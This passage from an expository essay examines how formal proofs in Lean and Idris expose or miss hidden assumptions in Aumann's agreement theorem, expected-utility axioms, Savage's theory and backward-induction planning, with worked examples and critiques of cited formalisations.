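where C is again the smallest public event containing the true state. In words, they must give E the same probability on the supposition that C is true and nothing else.

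Aumann's proof confirms this. If Ann's prior is μ₁ and Bob's is μ₂, steps 1 and 2 show that q₁ = μ₁(E | C), and step 3 shows that q₂ = μ₂(E | C). Each posterior is therefore the probability that the person's own prior gives E, conditional on what is common knowledge, and the two posteriors are equal exactly when Martin's equation holds.

Suppose Ann has the same prior and cells as in the four-state example, but Bob now learns nothing and his prior gives the four states 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Both give {1, 4} a posterior of 1/2 in every state, so they agree despite their different priors. But Ann gives {1, 3} a posterior of 1/2 and Bob gives it 0.8. These posteriors are also common knowledge, so they agree to disagree about {1, 3}.

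The equation is a correct weakening of the common prior assumption, but once the posteriors are common knowledge, it is equivalent to the conclusion that they are equal. The theorem is therefore informative only if we have an independent reason to expect the equation to hold. A common prior is such a reason, and it guarantees the equation for every event.

### Was anything new?

Kominers told *Fortune* that "the proof was implicitly relying on more than people realized" and that the structures in question "were never taught". According to Kominers, colleagues who heard about the finding said it made sense and that Aumann knew it. Aaronson had heard a talk about the Lean proof at CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), held for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary. Replying to Martin, Aaronson asked what the formalisation had taught us "that wasn't well-known beforehand",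 since everyone had understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior.

Aaronson seems to be right about specialists. The workshop's announcement includes common knowledge of the partitions in its statement of the theorem. Lederman's list appeared more than a decade before the Lean proof, and parts of it draw on work from the 1980s. In 2026, others were also working out by hand which assumptions agreement theorems need. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior or partitions, and without excluding events of probability zero. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) derives one without assuming that a single classical set of states underlies everything the agents might measure.

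Kominers has a better case about people who use the theorem without studying it, and one of Lederman's examples is Aaronson. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proved that two agents with a common prior can reach agreement to within ε by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much they know. Aaronson took this as a reason to look again at where differences in priors come from. Lederman objects that this overlooks other possible sources of disagreement. Aaronson now gives the conditions more fully on his blog. The agents must share a prior, be honest and rational, know all that, know that they know it, and so on.

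The theorem is also fairly robust to weakening the common knowledge assumption. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) shows that if the posteriors are only approximately common knowledge, they can still differ only by a limited amount. This does not answer Lederman's argument, because his agents have *exact* common knowledge of their posteriors.

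### What Lean could have found

A proof checker could have revealed Lederman's assumptions only if the author had first written the definitions in a sufficiently general way. The obvious way to declare a prior is as a function that gives each state a number:

`prior : State → ℝ`

This makes the prior the same for both agents and in every state. Lederman's first assumption is then part of the type, and a reader who checks only the theorem's hypotheses won't find it. The other three assumptions can be hidden in the same way. If the file *defines* a posterior as p(E ∩ cell)/p(cell), everyone conditions correctly in every state. If it represents information by a partition, axioms T and 4 also hold in every state.

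To bring out the first assumption, one would have to write something like

`prior : Agent → State → (State → ℝ)`

so that each agent has a prior in each state. Lean would then reject steps 2 and 3 until the author added a hypothesis that each agent's prior stays the same throughout C. Lean could also verify the Evens and Odds countermodel, which needs only simple arithmetic. But nobody would choose the second declaration without already suspecting that the prior might vary. (Types would catch smaller mistakes. Lederman sets up the Clarisse example with eight possible outcomes, and then takes as the true one a card reading "10cm × 11cm", which isn't among the eight.)

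An author can also delete a hypothesis and see whether the proof still passes, but a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem needs the hypothesis. Partitions satisfy axiom 5 as well as T and 4. Without axiom 5, the sets of states that an agent considers possible can overlap, so one can't simply add them up as in step 2, but Lederman proves the theorem without axiom 5 using a different argument.

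Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, which can hide an assumption. With this convention, the theorem for finitely many states holds without Aumann's condition about events of probability zero. If a cell has probability zero, both sides of the equation in step 1 are zero. If C itself has probability zero, both posteriors are zero and therefore equal. But the agents then assign probability zero to both E and "not E", which is incoherent.

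Formalisation might have helped more with infinitely many states. Before using the probability that something is common knowledge, one must show that this probability exists, because not every set of states has one. Green proves this for a wide class of infinite models in *Events Concerning Knowledge*. In Lean, the author would have had to supply such a proof before going on. Formalisation might also have exposed the mistake in an agreement theorem that John Geanakoplos published in 1989. Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, corrects that mistake by hand. Economists may find more errors like this as more of them put their papers into Lean, helped by libraries such as the one Garg (2026) presents in *ECONCSLIB*.

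Most of Lederman's argument is about what we should mean by "rational", which no proof checker can settle. The usual reason for assuming a common prior, which Aumann takes from John Harsanyi, is that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. This supports the claim that rational people share a prior, but not that they know which prior it is. One could reply that a perfectly rational person could work out the right prior by thought alone. Lederman answers that the right prior might depend on physical facts about chance. Even if it doesn't, it may be as hard to discover as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which a rational person can be unsure of.

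Philosophers also have to decide what counts as responding to evidence in the same way. In the 1980s Michael Bacharach and Jonathan Cave extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions, using a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would do something on learning that a Republican will win an election, and also on learning that a Democrat will, you should do it without knowing who will win. Lederman describes a businessman whose bookmaker offers fair odds but charges a small fee. The businessman would place a bet if he knew who was going to win, whoever it was, but since he doesn't know, he should keep his money. The example refutes the principle if "placing a bet" is a single action, but not if betting on the Republican and betting on the Democrat are different actions, and Lean would accept either way of listing the actions.

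## Expected utility: the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a proof assistant

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some numerical utility. One of these axioms, independence, closely resembles the sure-thing principle.

The axioms concern lotteries. A lottery p gives each outcome x in a finite set a probability p(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r yields the lottery p with probability α and the lottery r otherwise. We write p ≿ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q if she strictly prefers p, and p ~ q if she finds them equally good.

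| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries | p ≿ q or q ≿ p |
| Transitivity | If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r | If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r |
| Continuity | If q is strictly between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
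| Independence | Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves their order | If 0 < α ≤ 1, then p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r |

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that p ≿ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q). EU(p), the expected utility of p, is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes x. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

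### Calibrating the outcomes

The hard part of the proof is to construct u from the preferences.

1. Since there are finitely many outcomes, one of them, b, is at least as good as all the others, and another, w, is at least as bad. If b and w are equally good, u can be 0 everywhere.
2. Otherwise, independence implies that among lotteries that give b or w, she prefers the one with the higher chance of b.
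3. For each outcome x, continuity implies that there is a probability at which she is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives b with that probability and w otherwise. By step 2 there is only one such probability, which becomes u(x).
4. By independence, she can replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent lottery over b and w. The total chance of b is then EU(p).
5. By step 2, she prefers whichever lottery has the higher total.

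In an example from Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a traveller prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. Suppose she is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village. Her utilities are then 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for the village. Now let her choose between two lotteries:

| Lottery | Paris | Rome | Village | Expected utility |
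|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 |
| q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If we replace Rome in p with its equivalent lottery, p becomes a 0.65 chance of Paris and a 0.35 chance of the village. She therefore prefers p, although q gives her twice the chance of Paris that the original p does.

Li adds that utilities of 5, 3.5 and 1 would represent the same preferences, with a = 4 and b = 1. The second utility should be 3.8, because 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8. With 3.5, she would be indifferent between Rome and a 0.625 chance of Paris.

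### The theorem in Lean

Li formalised the theorem in Lean 4. A lottery over a type `X` of outcomes is a function together with a proof that it is a probability distribution:

`def Lottery (X : Type) [Fintype X] := {p : X → Real // (∀ x, 0 ≤ p x) ∧ ∑ x, p x = 1}`

Simple types can't express this kind of constraint. A preference relation is likewise a relation on lotteries packaged with proofs of the axioms, so cyclic preferences don't have the right type.

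Lean required Li to state several hypotheses that textbooks often leave implicit. The set of outcomes must be finite and non-empty, or there might be no best or worst outcome. Every mixture needs a proof that its weight is between 0 and 1. Li also split independence into one axiom for strict preference and another for indifference, and proved that together they are equivalent to the usual version.

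Li reports no failure in any step of the textbook proof, but the Lean proof described in the paper only constructs u and establishes its basic properties. Li gives steps 4 and 5 in prose.

The continuity axiom has a more serious problem. Li requires only p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, where the table above has p ≻ q ≻ r. This allows q to be p itself, with the following result:

1. Suppose the traveller strictly prefers p to r, and let q be p.
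2. By Li's continuity axiom, some mixture of p and r, with a weight below 1 on p, is better than p.
3. By independence, p is better than every such mixture, which contradicts step 2.

So the only agent who satisfies these axioms is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true of that agent, but the traveller who likes Paris best violates the axioms.

This version fails when q is exactly as good as p, because only a weight of 1 then works and the axiom excludes the boundary weights 0 and 1. Li defends that exclusion as making the axiom more precise than the classical one. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r fixes the axiom but adds two easy cases to step 3, for outcomes as good as b or as bad as w. Parsert's Isabelle formalisation, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, avoids the problem by requiring that some weight from 0 to 1, *inclusive*, make the mixture exactly as good as q.

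Testing the axioms on one ordinary agent would have revealed the mistake. Li writes that preferences based on expected utility satisfy all the axioms, but the code shown checks only independence. The traveller's utilities would have failed the check for continuity, because no mixture has an expected utility above 1. The code also contains a placeholder for an investor's preferences among four shares, in which every lottery is at least as good as every other. This happens to be the only kind of preference that satisfies the axioms. A second placeholder gives every outcome a utility of 0, which is correct for this investor.

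Li also uses the definitions to specify an AI system with aligned preferences. One condition, which the comments describe as avoiding catastrophes, requires that for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery the system finds at least as good. This is always true, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. Another condition is meant to make the system prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to. The formula swaps p and q, so the system would prefer the lottery people like less. Both conditions are well typed, so the errors can be noticed only by comparing the formulas with their English descriptions.

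Mistakes in basic definitions will matter more as other work builds on them. In the library Garg presents, for instance, the modules on voting, matching and fair division all share a vocabulary of preferences.

### A condition the axioms leave out

Many choices come without probabilities. Suppose each option is a list of results, one for each state of the world or each feature that matters. An additive representation gives each position in the list its own utility function and ranks options by the sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ). Expected utility is the special case in which each function is the probability of a state multiplied by a common u. A theorem Peter Wakker published in 1989 derives such representations from axioms about preferences. Earlier work by Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans helps to show when the utility functions are concave, so that each further gain adds less utility.

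Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalised much of this theory in Lean. They could not complete the construction from the basic axioms alone, and reduced what was missing to one condition, which their version of Wakker's theorem takes as a hypothesis. It goes by several names, including the Thomsen condition and double cancellation. For options with two positions, the Thomsen condition says:

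If (a, y) ~ (b, x) and (b, z) ~ (c, y), then (a, z) ~ (c, x).

Any additive representation satisfies it, because if we write the two indifferences as equations and add them, the utilities of b and y cancel. To see that it doesn't come for free, consider someone who ranks baskets of fruit by these numbers, where higher is better:

| | No pears | One pear | Two pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apples | 0 | 1 | 2 |
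| One apple | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Two apples | 4 | 5 | 6 |

She always prefers more of either fruit, whatever else is in the basket, so her preferences about each fruit are independent of the other. One apple is as good to her as one pear, so if her utilities were additive, the first apple would add as much utility as the first pear. She is also indifferent between one apple with two pears and two apples with one pear, so the second apple would add as much as the second pear. Two apples would then be as good as two pears, but she prefers the two apples, so no additive utilities fit her preferences.

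Li and colleagues checked a countermodel of this kind with three positions, which shows that the condition doesn't follow from the independence of each single position. Their abstract also claims that the condition doesn't follow even with further axioms, including tradeoff consistency, which prevents comparisons between exchanges from contradicting one another. But the model they cite for this has an additive representation, and by another of their theorems every such model satisfies the condition. The model instead lacks a sufficiently fine grid. The construction measures utility in equal steps, and in this model the steps always leave gaps. Lean accepted both theorems, so the error is in the English description of what they jointly establish.

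Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. For the main theorems here, it lists only three standard ones. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the theorems unconditional, because the list leaves out hypotheses written into a theorem's statement, such as the missing condition.

Lean did help them find one mistake. In proving that additive utilities are unique up to a common unit and separate zero points, they had assumed that the utility difference between two fixed values could equal any number. The assumption failed in a simple additive model, and they corrected it by letting the values vary.

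### Constant acts

Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. It represents an act as a function from states to outcomes:

`act : State → Outcome`

Modelling an act as a function from states to outcomes seems natural, since what an act leads to depends on the state of the world. Savage also assumes that the agent has preferences over *all* such functions, including constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. If one outcome is "staying dry in the rain", the corresponding constant act keeps the agent dry in the rain even when it isn't raining. Nobody can do this, but Savage needs constant acts because he ranks outcomes by ranking the constant acts that produce them.

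A dependent type would rule out the impossible act:

`act : (s : State) → Possible s`

Savage's proof would then no longer work as it stands. One could instead describe outcomes in less detail, so that each could occur in any state. "Carrying an umbrella" is possible in any weather, but it is welcome in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, and Savage's theory requires an outcome to be equally good in every state. Adding the weather to the description makes its value constant but brings back the impossible act. People may have preferences about impossible acts, as a defender of Savage can reply, but no actual choice could reveal those preferences.

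The function type also fits Savage's assumption that every set of states is an event with a probability. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a forum post, describes a strange consequence. Savage's axioms require infinitely many states. Suppose they are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each state then has probability 0, although together they have probability 1. An act worth 1/n in state n is better in every state than an act worth 0 everywhere. But for any N, the first N states contribute nothing to its expected utility, and the rest contribute less than 1/N. Its expected utility is therefore 0, so the theory ranks the two acts equally.

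### Why satisfy the axioms?

Lean can check the theorem that preferences satisfying the four axioms have an expected utility representation. The theorem implies that an agent with such preferences chooses as if she calculated expected utilities, not that she actually calculates them. Deriving a norm from it requires the further premise that a rational agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and Lean can't check whether anyone ought to satisfy them.

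The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A and pays €1 to exchange it for C, another €1 to exchange C for B, and another €1 to exchange B for A. She preferred each exchange to keeping what she had, but she now has A again and is €3 poorer.

She could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing the first exchange. Defenders of the argument have therefore designed sequences of offers in which even someone who reasons backwards from the last offer ends up paying. Another difficulty is that the basic pump works only on cycles of strict preference. A person may be indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, but still prefer a cup with one spoonful to a cup with five. These preferences violate transitivity, but nobody can charge her for exchanges to which she is indifferent.

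### Allais and independence

Maurice Allais's 1953 example is the most famous objection to independence. It uses a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of euros.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is much larger. No utility function allows both preferences, since preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), and preferring D to C requires the reverse inequality. The two choices differ only in tickets 12–100. Within each choice, both options pay the same on those tickets, so by independence they shouldn't affect the preference.

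Savage himself first preferred A and D. After arranging the prizes by ticket number, he decided that preferring D had been a mistake. Others look at the same table and keep their preferences, because a guaranteed million seems valuable to them in a way that comparing the prizes one ticket at a time leaves out.

Weakening independence a little is not enough to accommodate Allais's preferences. Herstein and Milnor proved in 1953, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, that a much weaker version of the axiom is enough for the theorem. It says only that if two lotteries are equally good, they remain so when one mixes each half-and-half with the same third lottery. Anyone with Allais's preferences who satisfies the other axioms must violate even this version. Theories that permit such preferences, such as rank-dependent utility, therefore have to change how probabilities affect the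 value of a lottery.

Another reply is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from just winning nothing, because it involves regret. If we list the outcomes separately, the preferences no longer violate independence. But if any difference may create a new outcome, we can defend almost any preferences this way. We then need an account of which differences it is rational to care about, and the formal axioms don't supply one.

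### Resolute choice and incomplete preferences

In a more practical argument for independence, the draw happens in two stages. The agent first learns whether her ticket is among 12–100. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. An agent with Allais's preferences plans to take the certain million if tickets 12–100 pay a million, and the gamble if they pay nothing. But once those tickets are ruled out, she faces the same choice in both cases. If she cares only about what can still happen, she will abandon one of her plans, and she might pay in advance to stop herself from doing so.

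Edward McClennen answered that a rational person can be resolute and carry out the plan she judged best at the start. Critics ask why she should follow that plan when she would now rather do something else. She can reply that she wanted the whole plan, including the risks that didn't materialise. The disagreement is about whether possibilities that can no longer happen still matter, which is close to the question the independence axiom was supposed to settle. Resolute choice also weakens the money pump argument, since a person with cyclic preferences could decide in advance which exchanges to accept.

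Completeness is probably the least plausible of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. Li calls it an idealisation. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If she found them equally good, then by transitivity an extra €1,000 a year in law should make her prefer law. If it doesn't, she wasn't indifferent between them, so completeness fails.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, without completeness, an agent's preferences can still be represented precisely by a set of utility functions rather than a single one. The agent finds p at least as good as q when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility.

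She may seem open to exploitation too. If she has the better-paid law job, she may exchange it for the music career, since she prefers neither. She may then exchange music for the ordinary law job, which leaves her €1,000 a year worse off than when she began. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Whether she may move from music to law then depends on which jobs she has given up, so this defence, like resolute choice, requires that the past can matter.

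## Planning by backward induction in a dependently typed language

Someone who changes careers, and may do so again later, faces a *sequential decision problem*. She makes several choices in a row, and each affects the situation in which she makes the next. The usual instrumental norm for such problems is to choose the plan with the best total result.

Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, use a toy climate problem as an example. The world is in a Good or a Bad state, and at each step a decision maker chooses Low or High emissions. Low emissions keep a Good world Good, and High emissions keep a Bad world Bad. After High emissions in a Good world, or Low emissions in a Bad one, either state may follow, and nobody knows the probabilities. The reward depends on the emissions and on the state that follows:

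| | Good follows | Bad follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 0 |

With this much uncertainty, a fixed list of actions makes a poor plan. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2017), in *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*, compare it to a driver deciding in advance to turn left, turn right, wait ten seconds at the lights and turn right again, which would probably cause an accident. The driver needs a policy, which assigns an action to every state she might be in. A plan for n decisions is a sequence of n policies.

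### Working backwards from the last decision

Two states and two actions give four policies, so there are 64 plans for three decisions and over a million for ten. Backward induction, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957, finds the best plan without comparing them all. Suppose the decision maker wants the highest total reward in the worst case.

1. With one decision left, Low guarantees 3 in the Good state and High guarantees 0. In the Bad state, Low guarantees 1 and High 0. So Low is best in both.
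2. With two decisions left, she adds these values to the immediate rewards. In the Good state, Low guarantees 3 + 3 = 6. High leads to 2 + 3 = 5 or to 0 + 1 = 1, so it guarantees only 1.
3. In the Bad state, Low leads to 3 + 3 = 6 or to 1 + 1 = 2, so it guarantees 2. High gives 0 + 1 = 1. Low is best in both states again.

She needs to evaluate only four state-action pairs for each earlier decision. The method relies on Bellman's principle: if a sequence of policies is optimal for the later decisions, then adding a policy to the front that is best given that sequence produces a longer optimal sequence.

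### States, controls and measures as types

Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*, wrote a general version of backward induction in Idris, so that users could solve a new problem by describing it instead of writing and verifying a new algorithm. In the notation of Brede and Botta's later version, the main parts of a description are:

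```
X      : (t : ℕ) → Type
Y      : (t : ℕ) → X t → Type
next   : (t : ℕ) → (x : X t) → Y t x → M (X (S t))
reward : (t : ℕ) → (x : X t) → Y t x → X (S t) → Val
meas   : M Val → Val
```

`X t` is the type of states that can occur at step t, and `Y t x` is the type of controls, or actions, available in state x. `S t` means t + 1. The function `next` gives the possible next states, and `reward` gives the reward for reaching one of them.

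`M` represents the kind of uncertainty. If the outcome is certain, `M (X (S t))` is a state. If the decision maker knows only which states are possible, it is a list of them, and if she also knows their probabilities, it is a probability distribution over states. `M` has to be a monad, which roughly means that it can represent an outcome that is certain and can merge two layers of uncertainty into one, as when a list of lists becomes a single list.

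Finally, the measure `meas` reduces uncertain rewards to a single value. Planning for the worst case uses the minimum. Textbooks usually use the expected value, which would follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the framework lets the user choose. In their paper on policy advice, Botta and colleagues treat the measure as the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty and make advisers responsible for explaining its consequences.

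### Plans that do not type-check

A policy for step t has the type `(x : X t) → Y t x`, the same as the shopper's policy but with a step number added. The available actions can also depend on earlier choices. Suppose a machine must perform operations A, B, C and D once each, with B after A and D after C. If the state records which operations the machine has already done, only A and C are available at the start, and a policy that begins with B does not type-check. The type of a policy sequence also includes its starting step and length, so the type checker rejects a policy for step 3 where one for step 2 belongs.

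A plan can still lead to a dead end even when each of its actions is available. In another example, someone moves between five columns, a to e, and can go left, right or straight ahead at each step. At step 3 only column e exists. Someone who starts in b must move right three times. They can go straight ahead first, but then they can't reach e by step 3. Someone who starts in a can't get past step 2, whichever moves they choose.

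Botta and colleagues therefore call a state *viable* for n steps if some control leads from it to a state that is viable for n − 1 steps. A policy must return such a control together with a proof that the control leads to such a state. The type checker then rejects any attempt to plan three steps from column a.

Under uncertainty, every possible next state must be viable, however improbable. Botta and colleagues point out that a tiny chance of getting stuck can therefore make the framework reject a solvable problem, and they leave open how to weaken the definition of viability. Users may postulate that their own definition of viability is correct instead of proving it, but the postulate may be false. Users must also fix the number of decisions in advance, which excludes games like tic-tac-toe that may end early.

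### What the first proof established

Proving that the algorithm finds optimal plans requires a definition of a plan's value, which the framework gives recursively. The value of an empty plan is zero. To value a plan with first policy p and remaining policies ps, one takes each possible next state, adds the reward for reaching it to the value of ps from there, and applies `meas` to the results.

With this definition, Bellman's principle has a short proof. Let ps be optimal for the later decisions, let p be the best first policy given ps, and let p′ followed by ps′ be any other plan.

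1. Since ps is optimal, replacing ps′ by ps does not make the rival worse from any possible next state.
2. Adding the same reward on both sides preserves this order. So does the measure, provided that it is monotone, meaning that improving some outcomes never lowers it. Hence p′ followed by ps is at least as good as the rival.
3. By the choice of p, p followed by ps is at least as good as p′ followed by ps, and so at least as good as the rival.

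Idris checked this proof and a second one, which shows that backward induction always returns an optimal plan. Both proofs concern a slow version of the algorithm. Botta and colleagues gave no machine-checked proof for a faster version, which stores intermediate results in a table, but suggested testing it against the slow one on small problems. They told users to choose "whatever aggregation best suits their specific application domain", as long as it was monotone, because the proofs assume little else about the measure.

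### Measuring at every step or once at the end

In 2019 Brede and Botta gave an introduction to this work at the Université catholique de Louvain. Marina Martínez Montero, who was in the audience, asked whether the stepwise value equals the measure of the total reward. To calculate this measure, one lists every possible course of events, adds up the rewards along each, and applies the measure once, to the totals.

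Control theory textbooks take the expected total reward as their criterion and prove that the stepwise formula computes it. The framework generalised the formula to other measures but used it as the *definition* of value, so there was nothing left to prove about it. The informal descriptions didn't make this difference obvious. The first paper describes a decision maker who maximises the sum of the rewards, while the paper on policy advice also mentions the "sum of measures of possible rewards", which sounds much the same.

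To see whether the two quantities differ, Brede and Botta considered a plan that chooses High, then Low, then High, whatever the state. From the Good state, this plan can lead to five courses of events.

| States that follow | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Good, Good, Good | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Good, Good, Bad | 2 + 3 + 0 | 5 |
| Bad, Good, Good | 0 + 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Bad, Good, Bad | 0 + 3 + 0 | 3 |
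| Bad, Bad, Bad | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |

The two calculations are then:

```
stepwise: meas [2 + meas [3 + meas [2, 0]],
                0 + meas [3 + meas [2, 0], 1 + meas [0]]]
total:    meas [7, 5, 5, 3, 1]
```

If the measure is the minimum, `meas [2, 0]` is 0. The stepwise value is then the minimum of 2 + 3 and 0 + 1, which is 1, and the minimum of the five totals is also 1. If the measure is the sum, `meas [2, 0]` is 2. The stepwise value is then (2 + 5) + (0 + 5 + 1) = 13, but the five totals add up to 21. The sum is monotone, so the framework had accepted it as a measure.

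The stepwise calculation counts each reward once, while the other calculation counts it once for every course of events that includes it. The first reward of 2 and the two rewards of 3 each belong to two courses of events, so the other calculation counts each of them one extra time, which accounts for the difference of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

The difference can also change which plan is best. Suppose there are two decisions, starting from the Good state, and the measure is the sum. Backward induction chooses Low for the last decision in both states, because 3 beats 2 in the Good state and 4 beats 0 in the Bad one. It then chooses High for the first decision, because (2 + 3) + (0 + 4) = 9 beats 3 + 3 = 6. This plan's possible totals are 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 9. Choosing High again whenever the Good state follows would instead give totals of 4, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 10. So the verified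 algorithm returns a plan that isn't optimal by the total criterion.

Few people would use the sum, because it favours plans merely for having many possible outcomes, but neither the types nor the first proof excluded it. That proof is valid, since backward induction does maximise the stepwise value, but the stepwise value was not always the quantity the decision maker was supposed to maximise. Rechecking the proof could not have revealed this, because the intended criterion wasn't in the files. Brede and Botta added the criterion as a second function, which is much too slow for large problems but follows the informal norm almost word for word. They could then require a proof in Idris that the two functions were equal.

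### Three conditions

Brede and Botta found three conditions under which the two quantities agree. For lists of rewards, they are:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The measure of a certain reward is that reward | meas [v] = v |
| 2 | Measuring in stages gives the same result as measuring everything at once | meas (merged list of lists) = meas (list of their measures) |
| 3 | Adding a reward to every outcome adds it to the measure | meas [v + a, v + b, …] = v + meas [a, b, …] |

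They proved in Idris that if the measure meets all three conditions, the stepwise value of every plan equals its measured total, so backward induction is also correct by the intended criterion. The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. The first condition covers the empty plan, and the other two let one move the measure inwards past one decision at a time. An anonymous reviewer suggested this proof, which is simpler than the original and needs weaker conditions.

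The sum violates the third condition, because (v + a) + (v + b) contains v twice. If rewards are combined by multiplication instead of addition, the sum satisfies the condition, since va + vb = v(a + b). Whether a measure is acceptable therefore depends on how rewards are combined. With addition, the expected value meets all three conditions. It meets the third because probabilities add up to 1.

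Brede and Botta leave open whether the conditions are necessary. They describe them as mutually independent, but for ordinary addition the first follows from the other two. Let c be the measure of a certain reward of 0. By the third condition, a certain reward of v has the measure v + c. By the second, measuring this result again changes nothing, so v + 2c = v + c, and c must be 0. Their example of a measure meant to fail only the first condition adds 1 to every outcome and takes the maximum. For the lists [1] and [2, 3], it gives 4 if one merges the lists first and 5 if one measures each list and then measures the results, so it fails the second condition too. The correctness proof doesn't depend on the conditions being independent.

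### Averages and medians

Other monotone measures give these results for the plan High, Low, High:

| Measure | Violates | Stepwise value | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | None | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | None | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | Condition 3 | 13 | 21 |
| Average | Condition 2 | 4.25 | 4.2 |
| Median | Condition 2 | 4.25 | 5 |

Brede and Botta test the average on the lists [1] and [2, 3]. The merged list has an average of 2, but the separate averages are 1 and 2.5, which average 1.75. The median also fails on these lists if we take the midpoint of two middle values. The median of the merged list is 2, but the median of the separate medians is again 1.75.

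For the average, the total criterion seems to be the faulty one, because it gives all five courses of events the same weight. If two possible next states are always equally likely, the five courses have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, and the expected total is 4.25, which is the stepwise value. Merging the lists discards these probabilities. When they are kept explicit, the two calculations agree. A mismatch between two formal versions of a norm thus shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

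Backward induction can fail to maximise the median even when the probabilities are explicit. Suppose a woman wants to maximise the median of her winnings. She has a 0.4 chance of winning 10. Otherwise, she chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of 9 and a 0.6 chance of nothing. If she reaches that choice, the median of the gamble is 0, so she takes the 4, and the median of her whole plan is 4. If she committed to the gamble in advance, she would win at least 9 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so her median would be 9.

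By backward induction, she should take the 4. To get the better median, she would have to be resolute in McClennen's sense and carry out a plan she no longer prefers when the time comes. This conflict doesn't arise if a measure satisfies all three conditions, because the plan that is best at the start is also best from every later state. One could take the conflict as an argument against maximising medians, or as a reason not to plan by backward induction if the median is what matters.

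### Later uses and a further repair

The framework's developers mostly apply it to climate policy, where people often disagree about how to define rewards. In their paper on policy advice, Botta and colleagues therefore formalise what it means for a harmful future state to be avoidable. If a procedure can decide whether a state is avoidable, one can assign a reward of 0 to the states to avoid and 1 to the rest, then compute a plan in the usual way.

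In *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023) use the framework to measure how much a decision matters. In their model, humanity repeatedly chooses whether to start a transition to a decarbonised economy or to delay it. The eight states record whether the transition has started, whether wealth is high or low, and whether the world is already committed to severe climate change. A decision to start may fail, because governments don't always implement what they decide. At each step, the program computes the best and the worst decision for a given goal, and the difference between their values measures how much the decision matters. One result is that trying to do the right thing remains rational for a wide range of uncertainties, even as success becomes increasingly unlikely.

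Jansson, Botta and Richter (2025), in *Optimization under uncertainty*, found another weakness in the original requirement on measures. A measure that gives every list the value 42 is monotone, since improving an outcome never lowers it. Suppose one option may cost 3, 2 or 2, and another 1, 1 or 0. With the constant measure the two options tie, so a program that minimises costs returns both as optimal, although the second is cheaper whatever happens. (Brede and Botta's first condition would also exclude this measure.)

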